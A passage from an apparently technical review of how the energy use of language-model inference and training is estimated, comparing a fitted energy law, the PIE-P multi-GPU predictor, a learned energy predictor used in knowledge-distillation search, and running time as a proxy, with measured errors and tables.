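The two longer requests need about the same number of operations, but the one with the longer reply uses nearly a third more energy. Attention design has an even larger effect. With multi-head attention, the cache term for the shortest request would quadruple and its total energy would rise to 72 joules, with only about 10% more operations.

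The law becomes unreliable outside the conditions it was fitted to. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, it gives 186 joules for 500 input and 500 output tokens, but Caravaca and colleagues measured 645 joules for a model of that size. Such a model doesn't fit on one H100 in BF16, so part of the gap must come from splitting it over several GPUs. The law's form may also contribute, because its work per new token grows with d × L, while a model's weights grow roughly with d² × L.

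Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues also apply the law to a typical request from a coding assistant, with a prompt of 68,000 tokens. They estimate that it uses 1,788 joules, or 669 if the server already has the cache for 63,000 of those tokens. The prompt is about 17 times as long as the longest one used to fit the law. To keep the law short, they dropped the part of the prompt's arithmetic that grows with the square of its length. That part is about three times as large as the part they kept at 68,000 tokens, by their operation count, so the 1,788 joules may well be too low.

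Batch size doesn't appear in the law. The measurements came from a server with 1,000 requests open at once, and the constants reflect that load. The estimate would be far too low for someone running the model alone on a desktop.

### Models split across several GPUs

None of the formulas above has a term for the energy that GPUs use while exchanging results and waiting for one another when they share a model.

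*Fine-Grained Energy Prediction for Parallelized LLM Inference with PIE-P* (Dutt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides a language model into parts such as attention and feed-forward layers, and treats each exchange of data between GPUs as a separate part. A statistical model predicts the energy each part uses, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the total. To find out how much energy GPUs use while waiting for one another, the researchers ran each language model many times and recorded how the waiting times varied.

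They tested this on a server with up to four RTX A6000 GPUs, using an external power meter and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average error was 17.6%, but it rose to 36.9% without the measurements of waiting time, so waiting and communication are too large to ignore. A formula based only on the lengths of the prompt and reply was off by 58.8%.

PIE-P was slightly less accurate for models left out of the fit. Its error averaged 20% when the researchers left out one model size, and ranged from 24% to 28% when they left out a whole family, such as Llama or Qwen. An older method that ignores communication had errors of 49% to 58% on the same families.

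These errors are larger than SIMPLE's 13%, but the task is harder because the energy covers the whole server and the models are up to eight times as large. However, PIE-P uses much more information, including the running time and the energy reading from the GPUs' own sensors, so someone has to run the model first. This makes it more useful for estimating a server's total energy without a wall meter, or for finding which part of a model uses the most energy, than for judging a design that has not been built.

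### Training a predictor on measured energy

Designers often use a program to search thousands of possible networks, and the program needs an estimate of each network's energy use to choose between them. *Beyond FLOPs* compares two such estimates in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". The search program, MORPH, varies features such as the students' width and number of attention heads to find students that are small, accurate and robust and need few FLOPs.

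The study first measured the energy use of the students that MORPH had picked. For detecting duplicated code, there was no significant link between FLOPs and energy (p = 0.16). One student needed 0.20 billion FLOPs and used 8,001 joules on the test set, while another needed 2.4 billion and used 4,423. For finding security vulnerabilities, the link was clear (p < 0.001) but had large exceptions. One student with 1.16 billion FLOPs used 41,122 joules, while another with 5.27 billion used 11,945.

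The researchers then trained a range of sample students, measured their energy use on a computer with an RTX 4090, and used the results to train a predictor of energy use from a network's settings. They replaced MORPH's FLOP count with this predictor, ran each version of the search 20 times, and measured the energy use of the resulting students.

| Task | Median energy, search using FLOPs (J) | Median energy, search using the predictor (J) | Change |
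|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | 5,356 | 3,605 | −33% |
| Security vulnerabilities | 10,506 | 14,219 | +35%, not statistically significant |

The paper gives the first saving as 39% because it divides the difference by the average of the two medians. The students that used less energy performed about a quarter more FLOPs with practically the same accuracy, so a search guided by FLOPs had been rejecting better networks. On the second task, where FLOPs were already a fair guide, the predictor didn't help and may have done harm.

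The study also used the predictor to search for student models that summarise code. The most efficient student used 90% less energy than its teacher, and its score for matching reference summaries was 15% lower. The energy saving doesn't show how much the predictor helped, because it compares a small model with a large one and the study had no FLOP-guided search for comparison. Size was misleading here too, since the most efficient student used 41% less energy than the most accurate one despite being larger (157 megabytes compared with 114).

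### Run time as a proxy

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so running time is a good proxy for energy wherever power stays nearly constant. On microcontrollers, energy and running time were almost perfectly correlated. In *Beyond FLOPs*, the main processor drew nearly the same power throughout, so its energy use depended only on how long the network ran.

A GPU's power varies more, but within limits. In the training runs used to test model FLOP utilisation, multiplying the measured time by a constant 241 watts for the A100 would give an energy estimate less than 30% off with both the smallest and the largest batch. Measured time already reflects the effects of waiting, poor data reuse and slow software, which an operation count misses.

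The Token-Energy Law tests directly how much is lost by using time alone. In it, Niu and colleagues estimate the energy of each generated token from the weight data read, the cache data read and written, and the measured decoding time. For Qwen2.5 7B on a GH200, the fitted formula is

joules per token = 0.012 + 0.119 × GB of weights + 0.180 × GB of cache + 140 × seconds

They fitted full and reduced versions for three models on a newer GPU, the GB300. The table gives the largest error across six combinations of batch size and context length that they left out of the fit.

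| Model | Data and time | Time alone | Data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 29.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 11.0% | 28.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 14.1% | 33.6% |

Time alone predicted energy use better than data alone for every model, and the two together did far better than either. A result on the GH200 shows why time helps. When the context grew from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the energy per token rose from 0.32 to 0.61 joules. By the formula, the larger cache accounts for only about 0.04 joules of the increase. Above 8,192 tokens, the serving software seems to have switched to a slower way of launching work on the GPU, which no one could have predicted from a count of data.

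Within each type of GPU, the fitted constants were almost the same for all three models. The constant for time differed much more between the two types, at about 140 watts on the GH200 and 200 watts on the GB300. Constants fitted on one GH200 predicted the energy use of a second GH200 to within 3.7%, but Niu and colleagues did not test whether constants fitted on one model predict the energy use of another.

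Running time is a poor guide to energy use when a change affects both speed and power. Spreading a model over several GPUs saved time but used more energy. Random data and FP8 with small batches both raised energy use much more than running time. Time is an even less reliable guide when comparing two kinds of chip, since a slow, low-power chip can use less energy than a fast one.

Time also can't be measured before a network exists, and predicting it brings back much of the original problem. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* multiplies a server's steady power by a time estimated from the prompt and reply lengths. When Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted a simplified version of this formula to each of their 13 models separately, the average error was 63%.
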